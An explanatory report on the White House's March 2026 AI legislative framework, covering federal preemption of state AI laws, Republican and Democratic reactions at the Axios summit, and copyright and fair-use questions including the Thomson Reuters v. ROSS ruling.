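# The White House AI legislative framework of March 2026 and the Republican divisions over it

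## What did the White House ask Congress to do, and why?

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent congressional leaders four pages of recommendations for a national law on artificial intelligence. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains 27 recommendations in seven parts, on children, communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, the workforce and the states' power to regulate AI. The administration cares most about the last part. It wants one national standard to replace many of the AI laws that states have been passing, and it needs Congress to enact one. Republicans tried twice in 2025 to get a ban on state AI laws through Congress and failed both times.

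### The legal terms

The framework is a legislative recommendation, so it has no legal force and Congress is free to ignore it. A statute, by contrast, is a law that Congress has passed and the president has usually signed. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can announce policy, but it generally cannot override state laws (Bullock 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*). A discussion draft is bill text that a member of Congress publishes for comment before formally introducing it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released one called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act two days before the framework came out, according to CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University.

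Preemption is the rule by which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress by its research service, divides preemption into two kinds. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, courts infer that Congress meant to displace state law, either because federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room or because a state law conflicts with the federal one. Congress can also add a savings clause, which shields certain kinds of state law from preemption. Courts have at times presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' "police powers", their general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare, unless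 it makes that purpose clear. But the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, so much depends on the statute's exact wording.

The White House is asking Congress to set a ceiling on state regulation of AI model development, which would forbid states to go further than federal law. A federal law can also set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which overrides state pollution standards weaker than the federal one but allows stricter ones. Congress imposed something close to a pure ceiling in 1978, when it barred states from making rules about airline rates, routes or services (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*).

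### Two failed attempts in 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill that President Trump called the "one big beautiful bill". It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban would have covered existing laws, and applied not only to chatbots but also to facial recognition and software used in hiring and housing, as the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reported. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214.

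House Republicans offered no federal rule to fill the gap, although Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has typically put one in place when overriding state laws on a new technology. They add that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there.

Senate Republicans also had to work around the Byrd Rule. They were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, and the rule keeps provisions mainly about non-budgetary policy out of such bills. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, states would have had to comply with a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for additional funds from the Broadband Equity,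 Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet infrastructure. Insurance Journal (2025) described the money as a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

The Senate's parliamentarian accepted the change, but 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the measure. Cruz then negotiated with Blackburn, who worried about its effect on state laws on child safety and privacy. They agreed to cut the ban to five years and to exempt some state laws, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice. Blackburn later backed out, citing "problems with the language", and joined the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

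That tally overstates the opposition. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, reported that Cruz voted to strike the provision after his deal collapsed, and that he maintained the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Cruz had an obvious interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who opposed the ban, also said it had looked likely to survive only hours before. The vote is better evidence that this text had lost its sponsors than that 99 senators opposed preemption.

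Republican leaders tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said on 17 November that they were considering adding a new ban to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Trump endorsed the idea the next day, writing "We MUST have one Federal Standard" and warning that China would otherwise catch up (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed the plan, and Scalise gave it up on 2 December. He told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban, but that he was still looking for other places (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

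### The executive order of December 2025

Nine days later, on 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, the administration argues against state regulation on the grounds that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. It also argues that some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models. The order singles out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems. The administration's third objection is that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's own borders.

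On the first of these arguments, Fu and Phillips-Robins examined the state laws in September 2025 and concluded that the feared chaos had not arrived. Forty-one states had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow. For instance, 22 states had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and 17 had restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Only Colorado had placed broad duties on developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins still thought the case for federal rules was strongest in model development, where a few companies sell much the same product nationwide. Their findings support a national law on developers more than they support overriding state AI laws in general.

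Since an executive order cannot itself preempt state law, Trump used this one to put pressure on the states through federal agencies:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and to make the states concerned ineligible for BEAD money not spent on building networks. Bullock cites an estimate of more than $21 billion for that part of the program.
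- The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, had 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models, starting within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list.

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, setting up its task force on 9 January. According to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor its funding notice by late June 2026, which left the communications commission waiting, and the trade commission had not issued its statement. The task force had an early success in Colorado, where in April it joined a suit by the AI company X.AI against the state's AI Act. Within days a federal court blocked enforcement.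 A statute could displace many state laws at once. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, points out that such suits take on one law at a time and that the challenger has to prove each law unconstitutional.

The framework comes from Section 8 of the order, in which Trump told two advisers to prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal policy that would preempt conflicting state laws. They were not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or a state's own use of AI. A draft that leaked in November had not mentioned children, and Bullock reads adding the child safety exception as a concession to campaigners with influence in both parties. He also thought it "by far the most likely outcome" that Congress would not enact whatever the advisers proposed.

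### The seven parts of the framework

**Children.** The White House asks Congress to give parents more control over their children's accounts, and to require age checks and safety features on AI services that minors are likely to use. It says Congress should avoid vague content standards and "open-ended liability", and should leave general state child-protection laws in force. It does not specify which services count as likely to be used by minors, or who would enforce the duties. CSET notes that child safety had not been a core part of Trump's AI policy before. It suggests that the administration may be acknowledging a popular bipartisan issue, or may be using it to make preemption easier to accept.

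**Communities.** The White House asks Congress to protect households from higher electricity bills and to speed up permits for data centers. It also wants more help for law enforcement against AI-enabled scams, and grants, tax incentives and technical assistance for small businesses that adopt AI. In the framework's only recommendation about the dangers of the most capable models, it asks Congress to make sure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand such models and that they plan for potential concerns in consultation with the developers. It does not name the agencies, propose a budget, or ask Congress to require developers to test their models or report what they find. This part does not explicitly ask Congress to refrain from anything.

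**Intellectual property.** The administration believes that training AI on copyrighted works is legal, but asks Congress to leave the question to the courts. It asks Congress only to "consider" letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies and a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas, which are AI-made imitations of a person's voice or likeness. Such a law would need exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. Many states already regulate deepfakes, and CSET observes that this section, unlike the one on children, contains no explicit promise to leave those state laws in place.

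**Free speech.** The White House asks Congress to stop the federal government from coercing technology companies, including AI companies, to ban, compel or alter content for partisan or ideological reasons. It also wants Americans to have an effective way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate the information it provides. The proposed limits apply to federal officials, not to what AI companies choose to block on their own. The White House does not explain what separates coercion from persuasion, or whether redress means a lawsuit, a complaint procedure or something else. CSET suggests the proposal may be an attempt to bind future administrations, since a later president could revoke Trump's executive orders on "ideological bias" in AI but not a statute.

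**Innovation.** The White House asks Congress to set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers can try out products under relaxed rules, and to pay for putting federal datasets into formats suitable for training AI. It does not specify which rules a sandbox would relax, or for how long. In one of the framework's firmest instructions, it says Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Existing regulators would oversee AI within their own sectors, and industry would lead in writing standards. Congress has often created new regulators for technologies it considered national in scope, including a federal aviation agency in 1958, after a series of fatal crashes, and later an independent commission for nuclear safety.

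**Workforce.** The White House wants Congress to use "non-regulatory methods" to add AI to existing education, training and apprenticeship programs. It also wants more federal study of how AI is changing the tasks in people's jobs, and more support for land-grant institutions, the public universities that grew out of federal gifts of land, so that they can offer technical assistance and youth programs. It proposes no new duties for employers and no income support for people who lose their jobs to AI. It mentions policies for workers only as something the studies should inform.

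The final and most consequential part of the framework, on preemption, asks Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalize a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model.

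The White House does not describe what the national standard would require of developers, which is a large omission. If states may not regulate AI development and Congress creates no body to do so, the job falls to existing agencies, most of which oversee a sector such as medicine or aviation rather than the building of general-purpose models. CSET infers that the administration would prefer Congress to bar states from regulating AI development without regulating it itself, though the text leaves this unclear. For developers at least, that outcome would be much like the 2025 moratorium, and it would invite the same objection that Congress was removing state rules without replacing them.

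The White House's announcement of the framework, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), numbers six objectives, from protecting children to training workers. Preemption is not one of them, but it appears after the list as a condition: the framework "can succeed only if it is applied uniformly across the United States".

### Who wrote it, and by when they wanted a law

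Trump had assigned the task to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and David Sacks, then the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks also credited chief technology officer Ethan Klein, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council and senior AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House unveils new framework to guide Congress on AI policy* (2026). Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) reported that Sacks's position was limited to 130 days and that his term ran out within days of the release.

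The framework sets no deadline, but Kratsios gave one in an interview for Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*: "This year. As fast as we can." He expected support from both parties, and said that he and Sacks had already met the leaders of the House and Senate majorities. In the official announcement, the White House spoke more vaguely of working with Congress "in the coming months". Midterm elections were due in November, and passing a law by the end of 2026 would have required Congress to settle within nine months a dispute it had twice failed to resolve the previous year.

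### Early judgments

House Republican leaders welcomed the framework on the day it came out. Speaker Mike Johnson, Scalise and three committee chairmen called it a roadmap that would give innovators "much-needed certainty", and promised to work with Democrats on a bill. In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, the R Street Institute called it "a sensible basis for AI governance", mainly because it expected that, without a national law, the most onerous state rules, chiefly from California and New York, would end up governing everyone.

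Dozens of House Democrats, including Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, responded the same day with a bill to repeal the December executive order. Beyer argued that states must remain free to protect the public until the federal government ensures that AI is safe.

Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* described the framework as a list of priorities rather than a concrete legislative plan. The White House had not tied it to a bill or resolved the long-running disputes over children's safety and state law. Axios suspected that the administration was mostly staking out a position so that it could later cite the framework as proof that it had tried.

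But Trump had ordered a recommendation, and a president who wants votes from both parties may do better to let Congress write the bill. CSET took roughly this view, calling the framework the opening move in a negotiation. It identified two requests that could attract both parties, neither of which depends on preemption: the study of AI's effects on jobs and the technical capacity of the national security agencies.

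The complaint is harder to answer for preemption itself, because the missing details are the ones Congress had been fighting about. Just Security's *Beware AI Preemption Trap* points out that the phrase "undue burdens," for example, has no established meaning in preemption law. It comes from a separate constitutional doctrine, under which courts weigh the burden a state law places on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Congress could adopt that test, but nobody would know which state laws had survived until judges ruled on them, probably one at a time. Senators had already seen nearly the same wording in the compromise that collapsed on the night of 30 June 2025. Cruz had offered to exempt several kinds of state law, and critics objected that the exemptions would not protect any law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

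## What did Republicans say at the Axios summit in March 2026?

Five days after the White House published the framework, Michael Kratsios, Representative Kat Cammack of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri spoke about it at a Washington summit run by the news outlet Axios. All three Republicans wanted Congress to pass a national AI law. Cammack and Hawley disagreed about how much a court verdict that day against Meta and YouTube mattered. Two days later, Axios published a story about Republican divisions that focused on their disagreement.

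### The date and the speakers

The Axios AI+DC Summit took place on the afternoon of Wednesday, 25 March 2026. Axios' *Takeaways from the 2026 summit* (2026) described it as the fourth annual summit, a half-day event with sponsors including Anthropic and Adobe. Axios' *AI+* (2026), a newsletter dated 26 March, placed the summit on the previous day and announced the next one for 3 June in New York. Some references mistakenly put the March summit in July.

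Axios's schedule (2026) listed twelve speakers, most of whom ran companies or cultural institutions. Cammack and Hawley were the only two of the more than 250 Republicans then in Congress to be listed. Cammack sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much technology legislation. She also chairs a task force on emerging technologies for the Republican Study Committee, a large group of conservative House members, according to The Floridian's *Cammack Announces Launching of Task Force to Harness Emerging Modern Tech* (2025).

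### Kratsios on timing and preemption

An Axios interviewer asked Kratsios whether the goal was for Congress to send a bill to the president's desk that year. "Yes, we want to try to get it as expeditiously as possible," he answered, according to Axios' 27 March story, *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*. The interviewer had brought up the deadline, but Kratsios gave Fox News the same one. The day before the summit, at the Hill and Valley Forum, a technology policy conference, he said that he and Sacks were "optimistic that we can try to get something done this year", as Route Fifty's *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step* (2026) reported. They were too optimistic. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, was still reporting on a debate over whether Congress should act.

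Kratsios told the summit that the framework was in its "early innings" and called it the start of a conversation with Congress.

His most substantive remark was that "we can't have preemption without other stuff attached to it," according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a 'give and take'* (2026). He called the deal "a give and take". As an example of what the administration would give in return, he said Congress would leave state governments' own purchases of AI alone. This was a softer position than the House Republicans' moratorium of May 2025.

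He was less forthcoming about what the law should require of companies. When Axios pressed him on jobs, child safety and rising costs, he kept returning to the "ratepayer protection pledge", a promise large technology companies had made to Trump that month to supply or pay for the power their new data centers use. Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026) noted that he offered no new specifics on guardrails for AI.

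### Cammack and Hawley on the verdict

On the day of the summit, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a woman who blamed them for her social media addiction. Axios asked Cammack whether the verdict should influence how an AI bill treats children's safety. She said it was not "the bombshell that everyone thinks that it is" but "more of a level-setter" for lawmakers trying to reconcile the House and Senate approaches to protecting children online.

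Hawley called the same verdict "hugely significant". A New Mexico jury had also ruled against Meta that week, and he hoped the two decisions would be a "wake-up call to Congress". He said the juries had decided that "no amount of profit justifies destroying a child's life", and that Congress should agree.

The two clearly differed about how urgent the matter was, but it is less clear that they disagreed about what the law should say. Cammack did not call the verdict wrong or argue against new protections for children, and both were reacting to news that had broken the same day. Axios presented their remarks as part of a wider Republican split over whether to make platforms liable for harm, but Cammack's quoted remarks do not show which side she was on.

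Axios reported on 27 March that Hawley wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors. On stage, he said a law should "prevent AI chatbots from targeting minor children", according to Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026). The bill he was promoting, the GUARD Act, is narrower than a general ban. According to Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), it bans AI companions for minors, meaning chatbots that act as a friend or partner. It also makes companies criminally liable if their chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, and it requires all chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

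The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April, five weeks after the summit. The vote is better evidence of Senate Republicans' views than Hawley's remarks there, and it suggests that he was not isolated on this issue.

### What they said about voters

Axios reported that Republican members of Congress showed "diverging opinions on AI's impact on voters and kids". The story has no Republican quotes about voters, but Axios' accounts of the individual sessions include some of what it leaves out.

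Hawley treated data centers as an electoral danger. If lawmakers let technology companies "run roughshod over voters" without requiring them to deal with local concerns, he said, "we will be punished". Unless Congress guaranteed that data centers would not harm residents' electricity bills or water, he said, "local residents are gonna start saying no to all of these data centers", according to St. Joseph Post's *Missouri U.S. Senator on data center moratorium* (2026). Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) reported that he had made a similar case in January, when he said Republicans should rally around electricity rates and the protection of children from chatbots.

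Kratsios acknowledged the same public fears but was more relaxed about them. In Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026), he argued that the administration could be enthusiastic about AI and still address people's worries, and he cited the pledge companies had already made as proof. Hawley, by contrast, wanted Congress to impose requirements on the companies.

That is a disagreement between Republicans, but Kratsios is not a member of Congress. Neither the story of 27 March nor Axios' two overviews of the summit contains a remark by Cammack about voters, though she may well have made one on stage. The published coverage is better evidence of a disagreement between Hawley and the White House than of one between two lawmakers.

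### The three sticking points

Axios named three subjects on which Republicans had yet to agree:

- **Children's online safety.** Some wanted to hold platforms liable for harm. Others preferred lighter rules on transparency and parental controls.
- **Copyright.** Republicans disagreed about how to protect creators while AI companies train models on copyrighted work.
- **Data centers.** Republicans were looking for a response to local anger over energy and land use.

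The evidence is weakest on copyright. Axios reported that attendees "grumbled about a lack of clarity" in that section of the framework, but did not name them, say how many complained or explain what they found unclear. They may have been lobbyists with a stake in the issue or just readers confused by the text. Axios also quoted no Republican lawmaker on copyright, so readers have to rely on its own statement that the party was divided.

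The closest on-the-record version of this complaint comes from an Adobe-sponsored roundtable that Axios held the same day and described in *Copyright protection in the AI era will be up to the courts* (2026). Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, called fair use "incredibly complicated". AI companies defend their training under this doctrine, which permits some uses of a work without the owner's permission. Other participants disagreed about whether courts should settle the question. Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said his organization had been supporting the process through the courts because copyright law already gave artists strong protection. Erin Harkey of Americans for the Arts stressed the importance of policy and did not want to leave the matter to market forces. None of the quoted remarks mentions the framework, so they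 show that the law was unsettled but not that the White House had written an unclear section.

Kratsios may have added to the confusion by telling the summit that the administration did not want creators' books, music and films to be "used as outputs of an AI model for commercial purposes". Outputs are what a model produces, but much of the legal fight is about what goes into a model during training, a question the framework leaves to the courts.

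### Was there a "widening rift"?

Nextgov, which covers technology in government, reported on the same sessions and found a good deal of agreement. Hawley had voted to strip the moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill, but he praised the framework for asking Congress to set a federal standard as well as override state laws. "That's a very different thing," he said. He saw "the makings there of a national framework that could really work" if Congress protected children, kept data centers from raising electricity rates and let states keep their zoning laws.

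Cammack started from the opposite position but reached a fairly similar conclusion. She thought it unrealistic to have no guardrails at all, but she shared the administration's worry about what fifty sets of rules would do to start-ups. She said avoiding that was "going to require some preemption" and expected the details to be hard to negotiate.

So both lawmakers accepted some preemption in principle, but it is much less certain that they would have accepted the same bill. Hawley was praising a federal standard whose contents the White House had not described. He also said that state children's safety laws should stay in place "no matter what", whereas the framework promises to spare only general child-protection laws, so a state law written specifically for chatbots might not be spared.

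Hawley's views are also weak evidence of what other Republicans thought. Axios had reported in January that he was breaking with many Republicans by opposing efforts to block state AI rules. In March it described him as a potential 2028 presidential contender, which gives him a reason to stand out. His disagreement with Cammack does not show how many Republicans were on each side.

Republicans were divided before the framework came out. On the day of its release, Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026) reported that mandates on technology companies had already split the party. Axios' story shows that two Republicans with influence over AI policy drew different lessons from the same verdict, and that the White House was hoping for a law within the year. The party's divisions may have been growing as Congress got closer to writing a bill,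 but the story contains no earlier comparison that would show this.

### The Democrats that week

The sharpest attack reported from the summit came from a Democrat, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who criticized a proposal from his own side. On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Senate Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centers until the country had "strong national safeguards". Warner told the summit that such a moratorium "would be idiocy" because China would move faster. He also thought it ridiculous to suppose that anyone could undo the development of AI, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026).

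Warner took the fears behind the Sanders bill seriously. He put unemployment among recent college graduates at 9% and offered to bet that it would reach 30% or 35% before 2028. He also warned AI executives that "the left and the right's pitchforks" would come for them if they ignored how the technology was affecting people. Hawley was kinder to the bill than Warner was. He did not endorse it, but said it "gets at" the need to address local worries about electricity and water. Deseret News (2026) reported that the bill had gained little traction in Congress by mid-May.

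Democrats also disagreed with the White House over state laws. At a reception on 24 March, part of the same series of events, Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina argued that the Constitution leaves the states power over public safety, including deepfakes and the use of AI in mental health care. She saw "a tremendous amount of common ground" on regulation and cited Utah and Alabama, both led by Republicans, according to Axios' *The U.S. Constitution should protect state-level AI regulation* (2026).

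Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, spoke that week at a separate Washington event hosted by SeedAI, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. He is one of three co-chairs of an AI commission that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced in December 2025. Gottheimer said the commission's job was to develop a Democratic perspective and a legislative agenda. He hoped his party would win the House in November and "be governing next year".

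Rep. Josh Gottheimer had not ruled out preemption. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026), which his office issued the day the framework was released, he called the framework a "half-measure" and said preemption made sense only if a comprehensive federal standard replaced the state laws. Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass a bill in the Senate, but Democrats had less reason to compromise in the spring if they expected to control the House in January.

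## Why was the copyright section called unclear?

Several parts of the framework's copyright section may have seemed unclear to the summit's attendees. The White House believes that training on copyrighted works is legal, in which case developers do not have to pay for it, but it also suggests helping authors and publishers bargain for payment. It suggests a federal law on digital replicas without describing one. The section also gives Congress more guidance on what to leave out of a bill than on what to put in.

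Republicans also disagreed more about copyright than the summit coverage showed. Blackburn and Hawley had already written bills that would make developers get permission before training on copyrighted work.

### The four fair use factors

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works, and developers make copies when they assemble training data. A developer without a license therefore needs a defense, and the main one is fair use. Under Section 107 of the Copyright Act, judges weigh four factors:

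- **Purpose and character of the use.** Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a different purpose from the original.
- **Nature of the work.** Novels and songs get more protection than factual writing.
- **Amount used.** Judges compare how much the defendant copied with the whole work and with what the purpose required.
- **Effect on the market.** Judges ask whether the use reduces the work's sales or value, most obviously by replacing it.

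Judges consider the factors together, and no single one settles a case. In the AI cases, the two sides have argued mostly over the first and fourth.

### What the White House wrote about training

The section opens by calling for creators to be protected from "AI-generated outputs that infringe their protected content". Kratsios made a similar remark about outputs at the summit. But infringing outputs are already illegal, and the White House makes no recommendation for achieving this aim. It does not say, for instance, whether the user or the developer should be liable when a user gets a chatbot to reproduce a chapter of a novel.

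The White House acknowledges arguments against its view on training and so leaves the question to the courts. It adds that Congress should not take "any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the issue. Read strictly, that rules out much more than a law declaring training fair or unfair. The TRAIN Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would let copyright owners subpoena developers' records to find out whether their works were in the training data. That bill and a federal version of California's training data disclosure law would both make copying easier to prove. Someone drafting a bill could not tell from the framework whether the White House would object to either.

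It is also unclear how long Congress should wait. The White House ends the section by asking Congress to monitor the court cases and evaluate whether creators need "additional action beyond that proposed here". That leaves room for Congress to act later, but the White House does not say whether one appeals court ruling would be enough or Congress should wait for the Supreme Court.

The White House also doesn't address how the developer got the works, which has mattered a great deal in court. A company can buy a book, scan it and train on it, or download the same book from a pirate site. The largest payment so far in an AI copyright case, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, was for piracy.

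### Collective licensing and antitrust law

A developer that wants to pay for training data cannot easily negotiate with millions of authors, and a single novelist has little bargaining power against a company the size of Google. Collective licensing could help both, but it raises antitrust problems. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two publishers agree on what to charge an AI company, they are competitors fixing a price, which courts normally treat as illegal without asking whether it did any harm.

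The music business has dealt with this problem for decades. ASCAP and BMI, which collect fees for songwriters, sell radio stations and restaurants a "blanket license" to all the songs they represent. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that such a license was not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no songwriter could offer anything like it alone. The Justice Department has kept both organizations under court-supervised agreements since 1941, and a federal judge can set the fee when either one cannot agree with a customer. Congress has also written antitrust exemptions into the Copyright Act, including one that lets music copyright owners negotiate jointly with public broadcasters.

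The White House suggests something similar for AI. It says Congress should "consider" letting rights holders negotiate together "without incurring antitrust liability", but that the law should not address "when or whether such licensing is required". According to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this would enable licenses without requiring them. Publishers could bargain as a group, though developers could decline to negotiate.

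The section's view that training is legal is hardest to reconcile with its idea of collective licensing, because if that view is right, a developer loses fairly little by refusing to pay. A collective could still sell things like access to paywalled archives, clean files or a promise not to sue. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, law professor Matthew Sag (2026) sees a market developing for access to concentrated, high-value sources such as Reddit. But companies pay Reddit largely because it controls access to its site, and few novelists have similar control over their books once they are on sale.

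Collective licensing could also influence the cases that the White House wants Congress to leave alone. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that Texaco could not rely on fair use to photocopy journal articles for its researchers. One reason was that a licensing clearinghouse already gave Texaco a practical way to pay. By making it easier to license books for AI training, Congress could strengthen the same argument against developers. The effect is far from certain, because the two judges who ruled on chatbot training in 2025 both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. They thought it was circular to call a use unfair because the owner could have charged for it. But publishers have been making the Texaco argument in New York, and Congress could hardly create a licensing system without affecting that argument.

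The White House also does not say whether authors would have to opt in, whether a license could cover past training, or how a collective would divide the money between a bestseller and a book that sold 200 copies. Nor does it say whether members could jointly withhold their works from a developer that refused their price. They would have little bargaining power if they could not, but competitors who do this risk a separate antitrust claim for a group boycott.

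Readers have even been confused about how strong the recommendation is. The law firm Alston & Bird told clients that the framework calls for Congress to enable licensing systems and establish protections against digital replicas, but the framework recommends only that Congress consider these steps.

### Digital replicas

Copyright protects works but not voices or faces, so an AI clone of a singer performing a new song may not infringe anyone's copyright. Legal protection for voices and faces comes mostly from state law. Tennessee has the ELVIS Act, and Washington State's governor signed a digital replica law on 16 March 2026, four days before the White House published the framework.

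The White House asks Congress to consider a federal law against the "unauthorized distribution or commercial use" of AI replicas of a person's voice, likeness or "other identifiable attributes". The wording does not cover making a replica and keeping it private, but it is less clear about what counts as an identifiable attribute. A catchphrase might count, and some artists would like their style to count. The White House also wants Congress to stop people from abusing the law "to stifle free speech online". This probably refers to bogus demands that platforms remove lawful posts, but the framework proposes no penalty for them.

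Congress already had a detailed model in the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn, the Democrat Chris Coons and other senators reintroduced in April 2025. The bill would give people a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, which their heirs could inherit. Platforms would have to take down unauthorized replicas after receiving notice. The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries and parody. It would override many state claims about replicas in expressive works, but not those that existed before 2 January 2025. The White House does not mention the bill in its framework or take a position on inheritance, takedowns or older state laws.

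The framework's proposed ban on state penalties for a third party's misuse of a model could also conflict with the ELVIS Act. The act applies both to people who publish a cloned voice and to companies that supply software whose main purpose is to make unauthorized ones. A drafter would have to decide whether the rule for software suppliers punishes them for their own conduct or for their customers', and the framework supports either reading.

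### What the courts have decided

The first American court to reach a conclusion on fair use in AI training ruled against the developer on 11 February 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The developer, a start-up called ROSS Intelligence, had built a search engine to compete with Westlaw, the legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. The search engine took lawyers' questions and returned relevant passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy.

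To train the tool, ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages that answered it well or badly. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. The trial judge found that 2,243 of the questions were so close to the headnotes that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

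The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reviews how the court treated the four fair use factors. ROSS's users never saw the headnotes, but the court gave more weight to what the finished product was for. Both companies used the headnotes to help people find the law, which made ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best".

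The second factor slightly favored ROSS because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. On the third, the court thought ROSS had taken more than it needed, even though it took less than a tenth of a percent of Westlaw's headnotes. ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million free opinions, and the court wrote that "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because ROSS had set out to replace Westlaw.

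Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea, which may well be true of a one-line summary of a legal rule.

The ruling's reach is limited. ROSS's system was not generative, meaning it wrote nothing of its own, and the Third Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in New York or California, where the main chatbot cases are. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* nonetheless reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in those cases almost immediately. If the finished product's purpose matters most, a newspaper can argue that a chatbot that summarizes the day's news does the same job as a newspaper, while a developer can answer that the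 chatbot also writes code and plans holidays.

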